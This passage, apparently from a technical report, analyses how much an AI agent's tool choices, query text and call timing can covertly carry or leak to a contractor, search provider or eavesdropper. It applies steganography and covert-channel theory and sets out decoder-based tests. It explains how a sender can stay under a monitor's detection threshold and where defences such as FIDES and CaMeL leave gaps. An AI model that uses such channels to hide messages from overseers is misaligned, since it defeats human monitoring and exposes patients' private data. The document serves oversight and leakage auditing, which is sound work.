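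A positive result is stronger evidence than a negative one. If removing the attention to a passage changes the answer and a matched control doesn't, the overseer can infer that the model was using that attention in that run. If nothing changes, the passage may still have mattered, because later tokens may have absorbed its content before the removal took effect. In normal runs of Ou's smaller model, blocking only the last few prompt tokens from attending to the request made the model lose the topic 92% of the time, compared with 25% in the larger model. Blocking every position from attending to the request made both models lose the topic every time. An overseer should therefore block all positions before concluding that a passage had no influence.

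Heavy attention on a passage is by itself a reason to run this test, which may still be worth running when attention is light. The test needs the text, the weights and a few extra runs of the model, so an overseer who can recompute the attention pattern can generally run it. A regulator who receives only a logged share of attention can't run the test, and should treat that share as a statistical warning signal whose error rate someone has to measure.

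Ablation doesn't show whether a log leaks information. The extra attention in Ou's experiment had no effect on the answer, but it differed between altered and normal runs, so a reader with a normal run for comparison could have learned something from it. Similarly, a change in the null space doesn't affect the head's output but still appears in a full record of the attention weights. An analyst who finds that part of the attention pattern doesn't affect the answer still has to count it in the log's capacity.

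## Bounding what tool-call choices can carry

Tool calls are part of the text, whereas an overseer can recompute routing and attention from it. The model samples tool calls, usually with some randomness, and other organizations' computers often run them. The hospital could delete its routing traces, but it can't hide a search from the company that runs the search tool. If a task lets the agent choose among tools, reorder calls or skip one, those choices can easily carry 7.9 bits per turn. A sender who has to look normal can send much less, often under one bit per choice. Some tool calls also reveal private information when nobody is trying to send anything.

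### Counting the acceptable alternatives

Suppose the overseer would accept any of $M$ ways of completing a turn. Let $R$ be the way the agent chooses, $S$ the secret and $K$ what the reader already knows. Then

$$I(S;R \mid K) = H(R \mid K) - H(R \mid K,S) \le H(R \mid K) \le \log_2 M.$$

The first inequality holds because the subtracted uncertainty can't be negative. The second holds because $M$ options have the most entropy when they are equally likely. The bound applies whatever the secret is and however the sender encodes it. In *Verifier-Bound Communication for LLM Agents*, Tailor (2026) proposes admitting agents' messages only after a verifier has checked them. Tailor also shows that colluding agents can reach the limit of $\log_2 M$ bits if no fixed rule decides between the alternatives and the receiver can reliably tell them apart.

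Suppose the hospital's agent deals with one patient per turn. It fetches the patient's lab results, medication list and appointments, and it searches the medical literature with one of the five equivalent tools. None of these four calls depends on the result of another, so the agent can make them in any order. At the end, it may also consult a drug database, which is sometimes useful but never required.

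| Choice in one turn | Alternatives | Most it can carry |
|---|---|---|
| Which search tool to use | 5 | 2.3 bits |
| Order of the four calls | 24 | 4.6 bits |
| Whether to consult the drug database | 2 | 1 bit |
| All three together | 240 | 7.9 bits |

The agent can combine any tool with any order, so the numbers of alternatives multiply and the bits add up. Over 50 turns the limit is about 395 bits. Tailor proves that the limits for single turns add up even if the sender adapts each choice to everything that came before. A 512-bit encryption key would take at least 65 turns, but the choice of search tool could reveal one of four diagnoses in a single turn.

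The hard part is deciding which alternatives are acceptable. If the literature search needs the medication list, only 12 of the 24 orders work, and the limit falls by one bit. People may also disagree about whether two tools are equivalent. Because the limit is the base-2 logarithm of the number of alternatives, an analyst who overlooks half of them underestimates it by only one bit per turn, but that adds up to 50 bits over 50 turns.

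### Free text can carry more than all of these

The count so far covers only the names and order of the calls. Many calls also have free text in their arguments, such as a search query or the body of an email. With a vocabulary the size of gpt-oss-20b's, each token could carry up to 17.6 bits if any token were acceptable at any point. Sensible text is far more predictable, so the actual limit is lower.

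Gaure, Koffas and colleagues (2024), in *L²·M = C² Large Language Models are Covert Channels*, measured the entropy of about a million next-token predictions by Llama 2 7B, an early open model, as it wrote stories in the style of a Shakespeare play. The average was about 1.15 bits per token. For about 40% of tokens, the entropy was zero because the sampling settings left only one possible token.

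At 1.15 bits per token, seven tokens can carry more than all the tool choices in one of the hospital agent's turns. About 345 tokens, the length of a medium-length email, can carry as much as the tool choices in 50 turns. These numbers are rough, since a medical search query is probably more predictable than a comic story, and newer models will have different entropies.

Hiding that much without detection is harder. Gaure and colleagues used a simple method to embed random bits in the model's token choices, then tested whether the choices still looked like ordinary sampling. The choices came close only when the hidden rate fell below about 0.5 bits per token, and even at 0.46 they did not match completely. At that rate, a 500-token email would still hold 230 hidden bits. The test also gave the observer exact knowledge of the model and its settings, which a real overseer might lack.

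How much the tool choices matter therefore depends on the reader. The contractor's log omits arguments, so the contractor sees mostly the names and order of calls. The search company receives the full text of every query, so limiting the agent to one search tool would do little to stop it from passing information to that company.

### The limit for a sender who has to look normal

A sender who used all five search tools equally often, to get the full 2.3 bits per choice, would look odd if the agent normally has a strong favourite. Cachin (2000), in *An Information-Theoretic Model for Steganography*, proposed a way to measure how odd. In this model the overseer has to decide between two explanations of the record: either the agent is behaving as usual, or it is sending a message. If $P_C(x)$ is the usual probability of option $x$ and $P_S(x)$ is its probability when the agent is sending, the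 measure is the divergence between them,

$$D(P_C \,\|\, P_S) = \sum_x P_C(x)\log_2\frac{P_C(x)}{P_S(x)}.$$

The divergence is zero only if the two sets of probabilities are identical. Cachin calls this case perfectly secure, because no test of the record can then do better than guessing.

Suppose the agent normally uses the five tools 90%, 5%, 3%, 1% and 1% of the time, so that each choice has an entropy of 0.64 bits. For a sender who uses the tools equally, the divergence is the maximum entropy minus the usual entropy, $2.32 - 0.64 = 1.68$ bits per choice, which is large. In 20 calls, an ordinary agent would use the most-used tool about 18 times, and this sender would use it about four times. An overseer who flagged any 20-call log with 12 or fewer uses of that tool would wrongly flag an ordinary agent about once in 2,400 logs and miss the sender about once in 66,000.

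More generally, if the overseer accepts a fixed rate of false alarms, each further choice in a long log of independent choices divides the best test's chance of missing the sender by about $2^D$, which is about 3.2 here.

A more cautious sender is much harder to catch. If the sender uses the favourite 80% of the time and each of the others 5% of the time, a choice can carry up to 1.12 bits, but the divergence is only 0.084 bits. It would take 20 such choices to provide as much evidence as one choice by the equal-use sender. Overseers with short logs should therefore expect to miss moderate deviations.

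If the sender has to match the usual frequencies exactly, the limit falls from 2.3 bits per choice to 0.64, the entropy of those frequencies. Fifty choices could then carry at most 32 bits, and sending a 512-bit encryption key would take at least 804 choices. But four choices could still be enough to indicate one of the four diagnoses.

Ryabko and Ryabko (2008), in *Constructing Perfect Steganographic Systems*, proved that a sender can get arbitrarily close to the entropy limit by using longer sequences, but the limit can be out of reach for a short message. *Computing Low-Entropy Couplings for Large-Support Distributions* (2024) shows that a sender who matches the usual frequencies hides the most information by pairing messages with choices so that their combined entropy is as small as possible. If the message is a single fact that is equally likely to be true or false, and the sender and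 receiver share no secret key, the best pairing for the five search tools conveys only 0.11 bits in one choice. The agent normally uses its favourite tool in 90% of cases, so it must usually choose that tool whichever answer it is sending.

Evidence from real agents comes from watermarking, in which a developer puts an identifier into an agent's behaviour so that its logs can be traced later. *AgentMark* (Huang, Tan and colleagues, 2026) asks the model for the probability of each available step, then selects steps that encode an identifier without changing those probabilities. This carried 0.49 bits per step, or about five bits per task, on ToolBench, a benchmark of tool use. It carried 1.2 to 1.3 bits per step in a simulated household, probably because several next steps were often reasonable there. Success rates on ToolBench were 59.7% with the watermark and 59.9% without it, so a drop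 in performance would not have revealed the watermark.

For comparison, Huang and colleagues tested a watermark that makes some steps more likely than usual. On one set of household tasks, it lowered the success rate from 89.5% to 78.8%. *Sequential Behavioral Watermarking for LLM Agents* (2026) explains that such changes can accumulate over a long task.

The watermark by Huang and colleagues preserves only the probabilities that the model outputs when prompted for them, and the model's ordinary choices might follow different ones. *Session-Bound Behavioral Watermarking for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026) also works from an explicit list of probabilities and does not claim that they match the model's true ones. An overseer with a good record of the agent's ordinary behaviour might therefore notice a watermark that is undetectable in theory.

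### When the overseer doesn't know what is normal

Few overseers have such a record. Rare choices alone make it slow to collect, since an agent that uses a tool in 1% of its calls has a 37% chance of not using it at all in 100 calls. The frequencies can also change without warning. Blankenstein and colleagues noticed that DeepSeek's tool choices varied unusually between runs of the same experiment, and traced this to a model update they had not been told about.

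They also swapped the descriptions of the most and least popular tools in a group, which shifted about a third of Gemini's choices on average. Rewording the system prompt changed which tools the models preferred. When they trained a small model further on text full of references to one tool, that tool's share of the choices rose from 0.6% to 12.8%. So a baseline from last month, or from another customer's setup, may be badly wrong.

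An overseer who is unsure of the baseline has to allow for a range of tool frequencies, and a sender can use whichever frequencies in that range have the most entropy. If the overseer knows only that the favourite tool's usual share is between 80% and 95%, the sender can choose 80% and spread the rest evenly over the other tools. The limit then rises from 0.64 to 1.12 bits per choice. An overseer who knows nothing about the usual frequencies has to use the counting bound of 2.3 bits.

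The sender doesn't need to know the frequencies either, because the method that Ryabko and Ryabko describe works for an unknown source as long as each choice depends on only a limited number of earlier ones. They also prove that for some very complicated sources, any method that hides information at a steady rate must be enormously complex, and they suspect that ordinary human writing is such a source. Language models weaken the protection this complexity gives, because the software that runs a model can read the probabilities of every token. The model itself is in a worse position to hide information than the software, because it does not control the random numbers that settle its choices.

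Normal frequencies usually depend on context too. Suppose the agent has two search tools and uses tool A for 90% of questions about children and tool B for 90% of questions about adults. If half of the questions are about children, it uses each tool equally often overall. An overseer who sees only the totals has to assume that each choice could carry one bit, but can lower that limit to 0.47 bits by also knowing what each question was about.

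A careless sender who ignored the patient's age and used each tool half of the time would pass a check on the totals. Cachin's measure computes the divergence separately for each context and averages the results, which here gives 0.53 bits per choice. The overseer with the questions would therefore catch this sender fairly quickly.

But the overseer has to recognise which contexts are the same, and small differences can matter a lot. Huang and colleagues reworded what an agent was told about its surroundings without changing the situation. The agent took the same step only 49% of the time. The average divergence between its stated probabilities was 3.2, well above the 1.68 for the sender who used five tools equally. An overseer who used the old wording as the baseline would have seen strong evidence of a hidden message that did not exist.

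### Calls that depend on what the agent has read

Matching normal behaviour offers no protection if normal behaviour already depends on the secret. Suppose the hospital's agent sensibly consults the drug database whenever a patient's file records a pregnancy, and only then. Anyone who knows this can tell from the tool names in the contractor's log which patients are pregnant. Cachin's divergence is still zero, because the agent is behaving as it always does.

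Computer scientists call this an implicit flow. The private data determines which action the program takes, and the action reveals the data. An explicit flow would instead copy the data into something that others can read. If one patient in ten is pregnant, the presence or absence of the call carries 0.47 bits on average. This average understates the harm to the patients concerned, because the contractor knows the answer for certain whenever the call appears.

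Content filters can't detect such a leak, because no message contains anything private. The hospital could have the agent consult the database for every patient, though many of those calls would be useless. Otherwise it has to keep the agent's decisions from depending on the file, or accept some leakage through the log.

### What FIDES and CaMeL prevent

FIDES, the labelling system by Costa and colleagues, guarantees explicit secrecy, which covers only explicit flows. Explicit secrecy requires that, for any fixed sequence of tool calls, what outsiders can read does not depend on the confidential data. It does not cover the agent's choice of sequence. In the pregnancy example, the sequences with and without the database call could each satisfy the definition, even though the difference between them reveals the secret.

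FIDES can still reduce implicit flows by limiting what the agent's planner, which decides the next call, sees. When a tool returns data with a stricter label than the conversation so far, FIDES stores the data in a variable and shows the planner only the variable's name. This way, a planner can forward three emails to a colleague without reading them. Costa and colleagues call a task data independent if one fixed sequence of calls solves it whatever the data contains. For such tasks, the planner's choice of calls can't depend on private data it never sees.

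Other tasks require the planner to use information from the data. To complete the items due today on a to-do list, for instance, it has to find out what they are. FIDES can pass such questions to a separate model that has no tools and must answer in a fixed format, such as yes or no. If the planner receives only $k$ yes-or-no answers about a file, its later choices can reveal at most $k$ bits about the file, however many calls it makes. This usefully limits implicit flows, but the limit weakens quickly with more questions, since 20 answers can distinguish about a million possibilities, and even one answer reveals the whole secret in the pregnancy example.

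User messages are a larger gap. FIDES treats them as public by default, although the operator can set other labels. If a doctor types a diagnosis into the request, the planner reads it, and unless the operator has changed the label, the system has no basis for blocking a search that reveals it.

The CaMeL system (Debenedetti et al., 2025) separates planning from reading in a similar way. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (Tallam and Miller, 2025) describes a design in which one model reads the user's request and writes a plan as a short program, while another processes untrusted content, such as documents and web pages. Every piece of data has a label that records where it came from and who may have it, and the software checks the relevant policy before each tool call.

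The planning model never sees the private document, but the behavior of the program it writes can depend on what the document contains. A loop might make one outside request for each abnormal lab result, so the number of requests would reveal how many abnormal results there were. A limit of 15 requests would cap this leak at $\log_2 16 = 4$ bits. An error that occurs only when a secret meets some condition reveals up to one bit per run. Tallam and Miller also mention timing as a leak that the labels do not prevent.

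They recommend that CaMeL switch to a strict mode whenever the length of a loop depends on a secret. This mode would block calls that change anything or ask the user to confirm them. They don't test how much leakage this would prevent. Strict mode might still allow a loop that only looks things up, since a search changes nothing, but the company that receives the searches can see them.

Both systems are mainly defences against prompt injection, and they assume that the planner is honest. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) explicitly makes the same assumption, treating the user, the planner's model and the tools as trusted. The designs' guarantees therefore don't cover a planner that deliberately sends a message through its choice among five search tools. They do limit what the planner could send, because it can't pass on data that the system has hidden from it.

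The remaining leak can be large in practice. Liang and colleagues measured how much a website could learn from the visible choices of web-browsing agents. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the website's reconstruction scored 0.89 for the concepts in users' questions and 0.80 for facts about the users themselves. They also tried four existing defences, including FIDES, and none lowered either score by more than 0.03. One likely reason is that much of the private information was in the user's request or the earlier conversation, which the agent has to read to do its job.

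## Bounding what the timing of calls and outputs can carry

Suppose four of the hospital agent's search tools answer in one second and the fifth takes two. Including the fifth tool raises the maximum information per call from 2 bits to 2.32. But a sender who used all five equally often would average 1.2 seconds per call and send 1.93 bits per second, less than the 2 bits per second possible with only the four fast tools. A limit per call therefore doesn't determine the limit per second when some actions take longer than others.

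Delays can also carry information. Under ideal conditions, an agent could send about 2.5 bits per second through delays alone by lengthening its hidden reasoning before each call. Other users' work makes the delays less predictable, which lowers the rate, but seldom to zero.

### Counting the messages that fit into a given time

Millen (1987), in *Covert Channel Capacity*, took Shannon's capacity as the measure of a covert channel's rate. Gligor sets out the method that Millen later developed for actions of different lengths. Suppose a sender can perform actions that take $T_1, T_2, \dots$ seconds, and the receiver can tell them apart without error. Let $N(t)$ be the number of different sequences of actions that fill exactly $t$ seconds. Each sequence starts with one of the actions, and if that action takes $T_i$ seconds, the rest of the sequence has to fill $t - T_i$. So

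$$N(t) = \sum_i N(t - T_i).$$

With actions of 1 and 2 seconds, each count is the sum of the previous two: 1, 2, 3, 5, 8 and so on. After 10 seconds there are 89 possible sequences, which can carry $\log_2 89 \approx 6.5$ bits. Over long times the count grows by a constant factor $x$ per second. Substituting $N(t) = A x^t$ and dividing both sides by $A x^t$ gives

$$\sum_i x^{-T_i} = 1, \qquad C = \log_2 x \text{ bits per second},$$

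where $x$ is the largest solution. For 1 and 2 seconds, the equation is $x^{-1} + x^{-2} = 1$, so $x \approx 1.618$ and the capacity is about 0.69 bits per second. To reach it, the sender has to use the short action 62% of the time. Each action then carries only 0.96 bits but takes 1.38 seconds on average. Equal use would carry a full bit per action but only 0.67 bits per second.

An operator could pad both actions to 2 seconds. If the receiver can still tell them apart, for example by the tool's name, the capacity falls to 0.5 bits per second. If they differed only in duration, it falls to zero, unless the sender can pause between actions. A sender who can add pauses of whole seconds can choose intervals of 2, 3, 4 seconds and so on. The equation then gives 0.69 bits per second again, so padding the actions alone would not have reduced the capacity. Even a fixed schedule leaves some capacity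 because, as Metere points out, an agent can always convey one bit by sending a message or not sending it.

### Two channels measured on Secure Xenix

Gligor applies the method to two channels in the Secure Xenix operating system. One works like the table of open files described earlier, with the sender either filling a table of files or leaving room in it. The time to send a 0 or a 1 depends on whether the table was already full, which gives four possible times. In the guide's measurements, three of these are about 18 milliseconds and the fourth, when the sender has to fill the table, is 30. The capacity is 47.63 bits per second, enough to send a 512-bit encryption key in 11 seconds. A simpler estimate, which averages the four times and assumes equal numbers of zeros and ones, gives 47.28 bits per second.

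The other channel depends on whether a directory is empty. It is much slower because a failed attempt to delete a directory takes about three seconds. The guide gives a capacity of 0.512 bits per second and a simple estimate of 0.572. These can't both be right, because a sender who used zeros and ones equally would achieve the simple estimate, and the capacity is the maximum rate. Solving Millen's equations with the times listed in the guide gives about 0.74 bits per second, and the same procedure reproduces the 47.63 for the file table. The method matters more here because one kind of bit takes several times as long as the other, and a good code uses the slow one less often.

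Both calculations assume that nothing else is running. Other programs can cut a channel's rate by up to about 75%, but the reduction depends on the machine and the load, so an analyst can't count on it. The guide therefore requires measurements with only the sender and receiver active, and treats the time they need to synchronize as negligible. This is sensible for AI services too, because a sender could wait until the server has few requests to handle. *CacheSolidarity*, a 2026 study of timing leaks in model serving, found that timing differences were clearer under those conditions.

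### How much noise helps

An analyst can still calculate what noise does to the rate. Moskowitz, Greenwald and Kang (1996), in *An Analysis of the Timed Z-channel*, consider a server shared by several users. The receiver submits a job, which takes 1 second if the server is free and 2 seconds if the sender has submitted a job too. Sometimes an innocent user's job makes a short reply look like a long one. If this happens to a share $q$ of the short replies, and $p = 1 - q$, the capacity is $\log_2 w$, where

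$$w^{-2} + p\,q^{q/p}\,w^{-1} = 1.$$

| Short replies that look long | Capacity |
|---|---|
| None | 0.69 bits per second |
| 20% | 0.38 bits per second |
| 50% | 0.18 bits per second |
| 90% | 0.03 bits per second |

The first errors reduce the channel's capacity most, but a little remains even under heavy interference. At 90%, a long message would still get through at two bits every 72 seconds, and a 512-bit key would take about five hours. Moskowitz and Miller (1992), in *The Channel Capacity of a Certain Noisy Timing Channel*, similarly found that in a model where other users add a random wait to every reply, the capacity reaches zero only as the waits become infinitely long.

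### Bits through queues

Queues add a different kind of noise, because a job may have to wait for the ones ahead of it. In *Bits through queues*, Anantharam and Verdú (1996) analysed a sender who chooses when to submit identical jobs to a single server and a receiver who sees only when each job finishes. The server takes a random amount of time to process each job.

They proved that, for a given average service time, the capacity is lowest when service times follow an exponential distribution. In that case, the time a job has already taken doesn't help predict how much longer it will take, so finishing times are poor evidence of starting times. The capacity is then $1/e$ nats, or about 0.53 bits, per average service time, which is 0.53 bits per second if jobs take one second on average. Telling the sender when each job finishes doesn't raise this capacity.

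Even when processing times are random, the least favourable server lets through about half a bit in the time it takes to process one job. Sundaresan and Verdú, in *Robust decoding for timing channels*, found that a receiver can achieve the same rate with a very broad class of servers by using the decoding method designed for the exponential server. The receiver can get information at some rate even if the server deliberately adds delays.

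The 0.53 bits are a maximum for exponential servers but a guaranteed minimum for others, so an analyst can't use them as an upper limit without checking how regular the service times are. If every job took exactly one second, the receiver could work out the submission times from the finishing times, and only clock precision would limit the rate.

Unlike this single server, a language-model server processes many requests together in a batch, which resembles several servers working in parallel. Sundaresan and Verdú (2006), in *Capacity of Queues Via Point-Process Channels*, showed that users who share one exponential server also share its total capacity, but that the upper bound rises in proportion to the number of parallel servers. With 16 such servers and jobs averaging 10 seconds, the bound would be 0.85 bits per second instead of 0.05, and with unlimited servers there is no finite bound.

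The server also works in steps, each of which processes a batch of tokens and then releases the results. *Covert Bits Through Queues* (2016) notes that a comparable theory exists for queues that run in discrete steps, with a geometric distribution in place of the exponential one. But the length of a serving step depends largely on how much work it contains, so step lengths are probably more regular than they would be under either distribution. These results therefore suggest that batching will not remove a timing channel, but they do not give a limit for any particular service.

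A receiver may be able to get information from a sender without seeing the sender's jobs. Ghassami and Kiyavash (2017), in *A Covert Queueing Channel in FCFS Schedulers*, calculated how much information one user can send to another when a shared server handles jobs in order of arrival and the receiver observes only delays to its own jobs. They found that significant leakage was possible.

Sun and Xiao (2026), in *Where the Savings Go*, observed the same kind of dependence in model-serving software, which can save time by storing its work on a prompt and reusing it when another prompt begins with the same text. On an idle server, reusing 1,024 tokens made all 16 requests queued behind that prompt finish 68 to 69 milliseconds earlier. Even with replayed production traffic at up to half the server's capacity, an observer could tell from a single test, with about 99% accuracy, whether a text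 of at least 256 tokens had been stored. Hiding the time difference on an idle server would have required random delays averaging about 9 to 16 times that difference.

The effect may be much harder to see on a large commercial service. Sun and Xiao (2026), in *Isonomy*, sent either a very long or a very short prompt to services from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, and found no difference in the response times of other requests beyond measurement noise. From one neighbouring request, their classifier would have guessed the prompt's length correctly at most 51.9% of the time, against 50% by chance. The long prompt was easy to detect from its own response time. This is good evidence about the placements and times they tested, though another route through the same service might behave differently.

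### Which delays a model can influence

The interval between two of the agent's calls includes the model's response time and the wait for the tool. *Mirage* (2026) divides a model's response time into the wait for the first token and the gaps between later ones. The wait for the first token consists of time spent in the network, in the queue and reading the prompt.

| Part of the delay | Can the running model influence it? |
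|---|---|
| Network and queue | Hardly, since it depends mostly on other traffic |
| Reading the prompt | Yes, by fetching longer or shorter documents beforehand |
| Writing reasoning and output | Yes, through the number of tokens |
| Gap between tokens | Slightly, through the choice of words |
| Running the tool | Yes, through the choice of tool and arguments |

The time between tokens depends on the text in two ways. Many services use speculative decoding, in which a fast method drafts several tokens and the main model checks them together, so predictable text comes out faster. In a mixture-of-experts model, according to Sun and Xiao, the time for a step also depends on the text, because the text determines which experts run. Expert routing could therefore affect the timing an outsider sees even if nobody shares the routing trace.

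A model influences all these delays through its text and tool calls so, as with routing, an overseer who has the complete transcript, including the reasoning, learns nothing more from the timestamps about what the model was trying to convey. The timestamps may still reveal something about other users' requests or the state of a tool, and dishonest serving software could add delays that don't correspond to anything in the text. The contractor's log, however, contains times but no reasoning, so a long pause may show the contractor that the agent reasoned at length about a patient.

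### What the reader's clock resolves

How much the contractor could learn depends on the smallest difference in time that the log preserves. Suppose the agent's calls are always at least 2 seconds apart, and the agent can lengthen the interval in increments of $r$ seconds. The possible intervals are $2, 2+r, 2+2r$ and so on. Millen's equation then simplifies to

$$x^{-2} + x^{-r} = 1.$$

If each token of reasoning takes 20 milliseconds, the agent can't control the interval more finely than that. The serving software could do so.

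| Smallest difference that counts | Capacity |
|---|---|
| 1 second | 0.69 bits per second |
| 0.1 seconds | 1.62 bits per second |
| 0.02 seconds, one reasoning token | 2.45 bits per second |
| 0.001 seconds, serving software only | 4.21 bits per second |

Making the clock a thousand times coarser cuts the capacity only to about a sixth, because it mainly reduces the number of choices per call, and the number of bits changes slowly with the number of choices. A cap on reasoning wouldn't help much either, because the agent would write only about 29 extra tokens per call on average to send 2.45 bits per second, or 6.3 bits per interval. The choice and order of tools could carry 7.9 bits in one of the hospital agent's turns, so timing deserves similar attention in the analysis.

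These limits assume that every other delay is constant. If queue and tool delays vary unpredictably by about a second, single tokens will be hard to detect in one interval, and the real rate will be far lower. An analyst could put measured delays into a model that includes noise, but should use those from the quietest period. The guide's reasoning about maximum capacity applies here too.

Different readers also get their timing information from different sources. The contractor has the log's timestamps, which the hospital can round. The search company records when each query arrives, with some variation from the network. An eavesdropper on the connection to the model sees when each packet is sent, and another customer of the service sees only changes in its own response times. Rounding the log's timestamps does not affect what these other three can measure.

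### Timing leaks from language-model services

Experiments on existing services and models show that timing carries information about what they are doing. The classifiers in *Whisper Leak*, which recognized a conversation's topic from encrypted traffic, relied mainly on packet sizes. For a typical model, they scored about 97% from sizes alone and about 71% from timing alone, where guessing would score roughly 50%. Sending tokens in larger groups did not necessarily hide the topic. Gemini 1.5 Flash sent an estimated 55 tokens per packet, but the classifiers still scored 83% from timing alone, slightly more than from sizes alone. These models are now old, so the numbers are a poor guide to current services.

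Total response time can also reveal information. *Whisper Leak* describes earlier work by Zhang and colleagues, who found that the number of output tokens in a translation task depends on the target language. An observer can estimate that number from how long the answer takes. *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses* (2026), a survey, reports that speculative decoding let observers identify queries with over 90% accuracy, though they used packet sizes and the boundaries between steps as well as time.

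Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks*, measured some of this leakage in bits. They ran ten fairly small models on their own server and recorded the encrypted traffic. They estimated that the gaps between response packets carried 1.68 of the 3.32 bits needed to identify one of ten equally likely models. The typical gap ranged from about 19 to 52 milliseconds across models. They also trained a classifier to guess from timing which of six kinds of prompt a model was answering, such as a request for code or a summary. It was right 55% of the time on prompts it had not seen, compared with 17% for chance.

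Their tests on groups of agents are closest to the hospital's situation. They removed all information about packet sizes and data volumes, then tried to infer from the rhythm and direction of the traffic which of ten kinds of task the agents were working on. They succeeded 54% to 59% of the time, depending on how the agents were organized. By Fano's inequality, that accuracy means the pattern carried at least 0.87 bits about the task. A contractor who sees only call times might also be able to tell a routine case from a complicated one.

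None of these experiments shows a model signalling deliberately, because none gave a model a secret and tested whether it would vary its delays to convey that secret. The ten models differed in speed partly because of their size and design, which a running model can't choose. Prompts about code produced different timing from requests for summaries because they led to different answers, and the observers had to learn those differences from labelled examples.

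## Measuring leakage, and what tests of current models found

An upper limit shows only how much the hospital's log could reveal. To measure how much it does reveal, the hospital can put known diagnoses into test files, run the agent, and train a program to guess the diagnoses from the log. If the program picks the correct diagnosis from four equally likely ones 95% of the time, the log leaks at least 1.6 bits. If the program fails, the log may still leak, because a better program might succeed. In experiments, language models hid information in text when trained or instructed to, and in one study because they were rewarded for it. None of the studies discussed so far tested whether a model would convey a secret through its expert routing or attention pattern.

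### Why a failed decoder proves little

A decoder is any program that guesses the secret from the recorded signal. Its guess $\hat S$ depends only on the record $R$, so the guess can't contain more information about the secret $S$ than the record does:

$$I(S;R) \ge I(S;\hat S).$$

A good score on new cases therefore proves a leak of at least a certain size, even if nobody understands how the decoder works, but a bad score may only mean that the decoder is bad. For example, if a secret determines only whether two tool choices match, a decoder that looks at one choice at a time will never do better than guessing. Nuriyev and Kulp's decoder likewise recovered much more text from routing traces when it could use the neighbouring tokens. If the sender has encrypted the secret, even an excellent decoder may fail because it lacks the key that lets the intended receiver read the whole secret.

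The hospital therefore needs upper limits on the leak as well as decoders. The agent's choices in one turn can carry up to 7.9 bits, but a four-way diagnosis contains only two, so if a decoder recovers 1.6 bits, the true leak is between 1.6 and 2. If every decoder fails, the leak could still be anywhere from 0 to 2 bits, and the hospital can rule out a leak only by lowering the upper limit, for example by removing some of the agent's choices.

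### A test with planted diagnoses

Suppose the hospital creates 500 artificial patients and randomly assigns one of the four diagnoses to each. It should also adjust details that normally vary with the diagnosis, such as medication, because the contractor could infer the diagnosis from a search that the medication prompted. The agent then handles the patients in random order, and the hospital saves the log exactly as the contractor would receive it.

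The random assignment rules out other explanations for a correlation. If the hospital ran all the diabetes files on a Monday, a decoder could score perfectly by reading the dates. Revankar, Chauhan and colleagues had a similar problem with *Mirage*, a monitor that reads a model's internal state (unrelated to the work on response times with the same name). Their classifier was meant to predict whether a model would encode a password itself or hand the job to a tool. It seemed to do this perfectly even from the numbers that enter the network's first layer, before the model has computed anything, but it was only picking up differences in the last word of the prompts. When they matched the prompts more carefully, the score on those numbers fell to 0.5, the level of guessing (1 is perfect). The average score from the later layers was still 0.977, so the model's own computation did contain the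 information.

Next, the hospital trains decoders on 400 of the logs and tests them on the other 100. If the agent handles a patient more than once, all of that patient's logs must go into the same group, or a decoder may just recognise the patient. Each decoder should see whole logs, since the leak may lie in a combination of entries. It should also get anything the contractor already knows, such as which clinic the patient attends. The leak is whatever the logs let a decoder infer beyond its best guess from that knowledge alone.

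Trying several decoders makes sense, but choosing the best one by its score on the test logs can overstate the leakage. If 20 decoders each guessed at random the diagnoses in 100 logs, the best would typically get about 33% right, although chance is 25%. The hospital can avoid this by choosing the decoder on part of the training data and using the test logs only once. As a check, it can also shuffle the diagnoses among the logs and repeat the whole procedure. Accuracy should then be close to chance.

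This test measures any dependence of the log on the diagnosis, deliberate or not. Because the hospital chose the diagnoses at random, it can infer that they caused the differences in the log, but not whether the agent was trying to send a message. The agent's intent doesn't matter under a policy that forbids the contractor to learn diagnoses.

For routing or attention, it helps to train a second decoder on the text alone. If the decoder that reads the trace does better, the trace only presents the text's information in a more convenient form. When an auditor gets the trace but not the text, the trace decoder's score matters regardless of how well the text decoder does.

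### Converting accuracy into bits

Fano's inequality, which gave the limit on what a routing trace leaves hidden, also converts a decoder's accuracy into a minimum leak. Suppose there are $M$ equally likely secrets and the decoder is wrong in a share $e$ of cases. A wrong guess leaves at most $M-1$ possibilities, so the remaining uncertainty is

$$H(S \mid \hat S) \le h(e) + e\log_2(M-1).$$

Subtracting this from the original uncertainty of $\log_2 M$ bits gives the minimum leak:

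$$I(S;R) \ge \log_2 M - h(e) - e\log_2(M-1).$$

With four diagnoses and 95% accuracy, this is $2 - 0.29 - 0.08 = 1.63$ bits.

| Accuracy on a four-way secret | Leak is at least |
|---|---|
| 25% (guessing) | 0 bits |
| 40% | 0.08 bits |
| 50% | 0.21 bits |
| 75% | 0.79 bits |
| 90% | 1.37 bits |
| 95% | 1.63 bits |
| 99% | 1.90 bits |

The minimum can be far below the true leak. Suppose the log reveals only whether the diagnosis is one of the first two or one of the last two, which is exactly one bit. A decoder can at best pick one diagnosis from the right pair, so it is correct half the time, and Fano's inequality gives only 0.21 bits. The analyst can get a closer estimate by counting how often each guess occurs with each true diagnosis and calculating the mutual information from those counts. If the decoder always picks the same diagnosis from each pair, this calculation gives the full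 bit.

The accuracy is itself an estimate. If the decoder gets 95 of 100 test logs right, its long-run accuracy could plausibly be as low as 89%, which would mean a leak of at least 1.3 bits. More test logs would narrow the range.

Accuracy is also misleading when some secrets are much more common than others. If 85% of real patients have one diagnosis and 5% have each of the other three, a decoder that ignores the log and always names the common one is right 85% of the time. The diagnosis has 0.85 bits of entropy, so no log can reveal more than that on average. Making the diagnoses equally common in the planted test makes it easier to interpret, but its result in bits doesn't carry over directly to the real patients.

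### Why small samples exaggerate leakage

For a simple signal, the analyst could skip the decoder, count how often each tool occurs with each diagnosis, and put those frequencies into the formula for mutual information. This "plug-in estimate" is usually too high on small samples.

The problem begins with entropy, which the same method underestimates, as it did for the routing paths that Gu and colleagues counted. For ten flips of a fair coin, the plug-in estimate averages 0.92 bits instead of one, because the flips rarely give exactly five heads. The Miller–Madow correction adds

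$$\frac{m-1}{2N\ln 2} \text{ bits},$$

where $m$ is the number of different values that appeared and $N$ is the number of observations. For ten flips this is usually 0.07 bits, which brings the average to 0.996.

Mutual information equals $H(S) + H(R) - H(S,R)$. The last term is the entropy of the two variables together, which has the most possible values and so the largest underestimate. Because the formula subtracts it, the final result comes out too high. With $a$ possible secrets and $b$ possible signals, the excess is about

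$$\frac{(a-1)(b-1)}{2N\ln 2} \text{ bits.}$$

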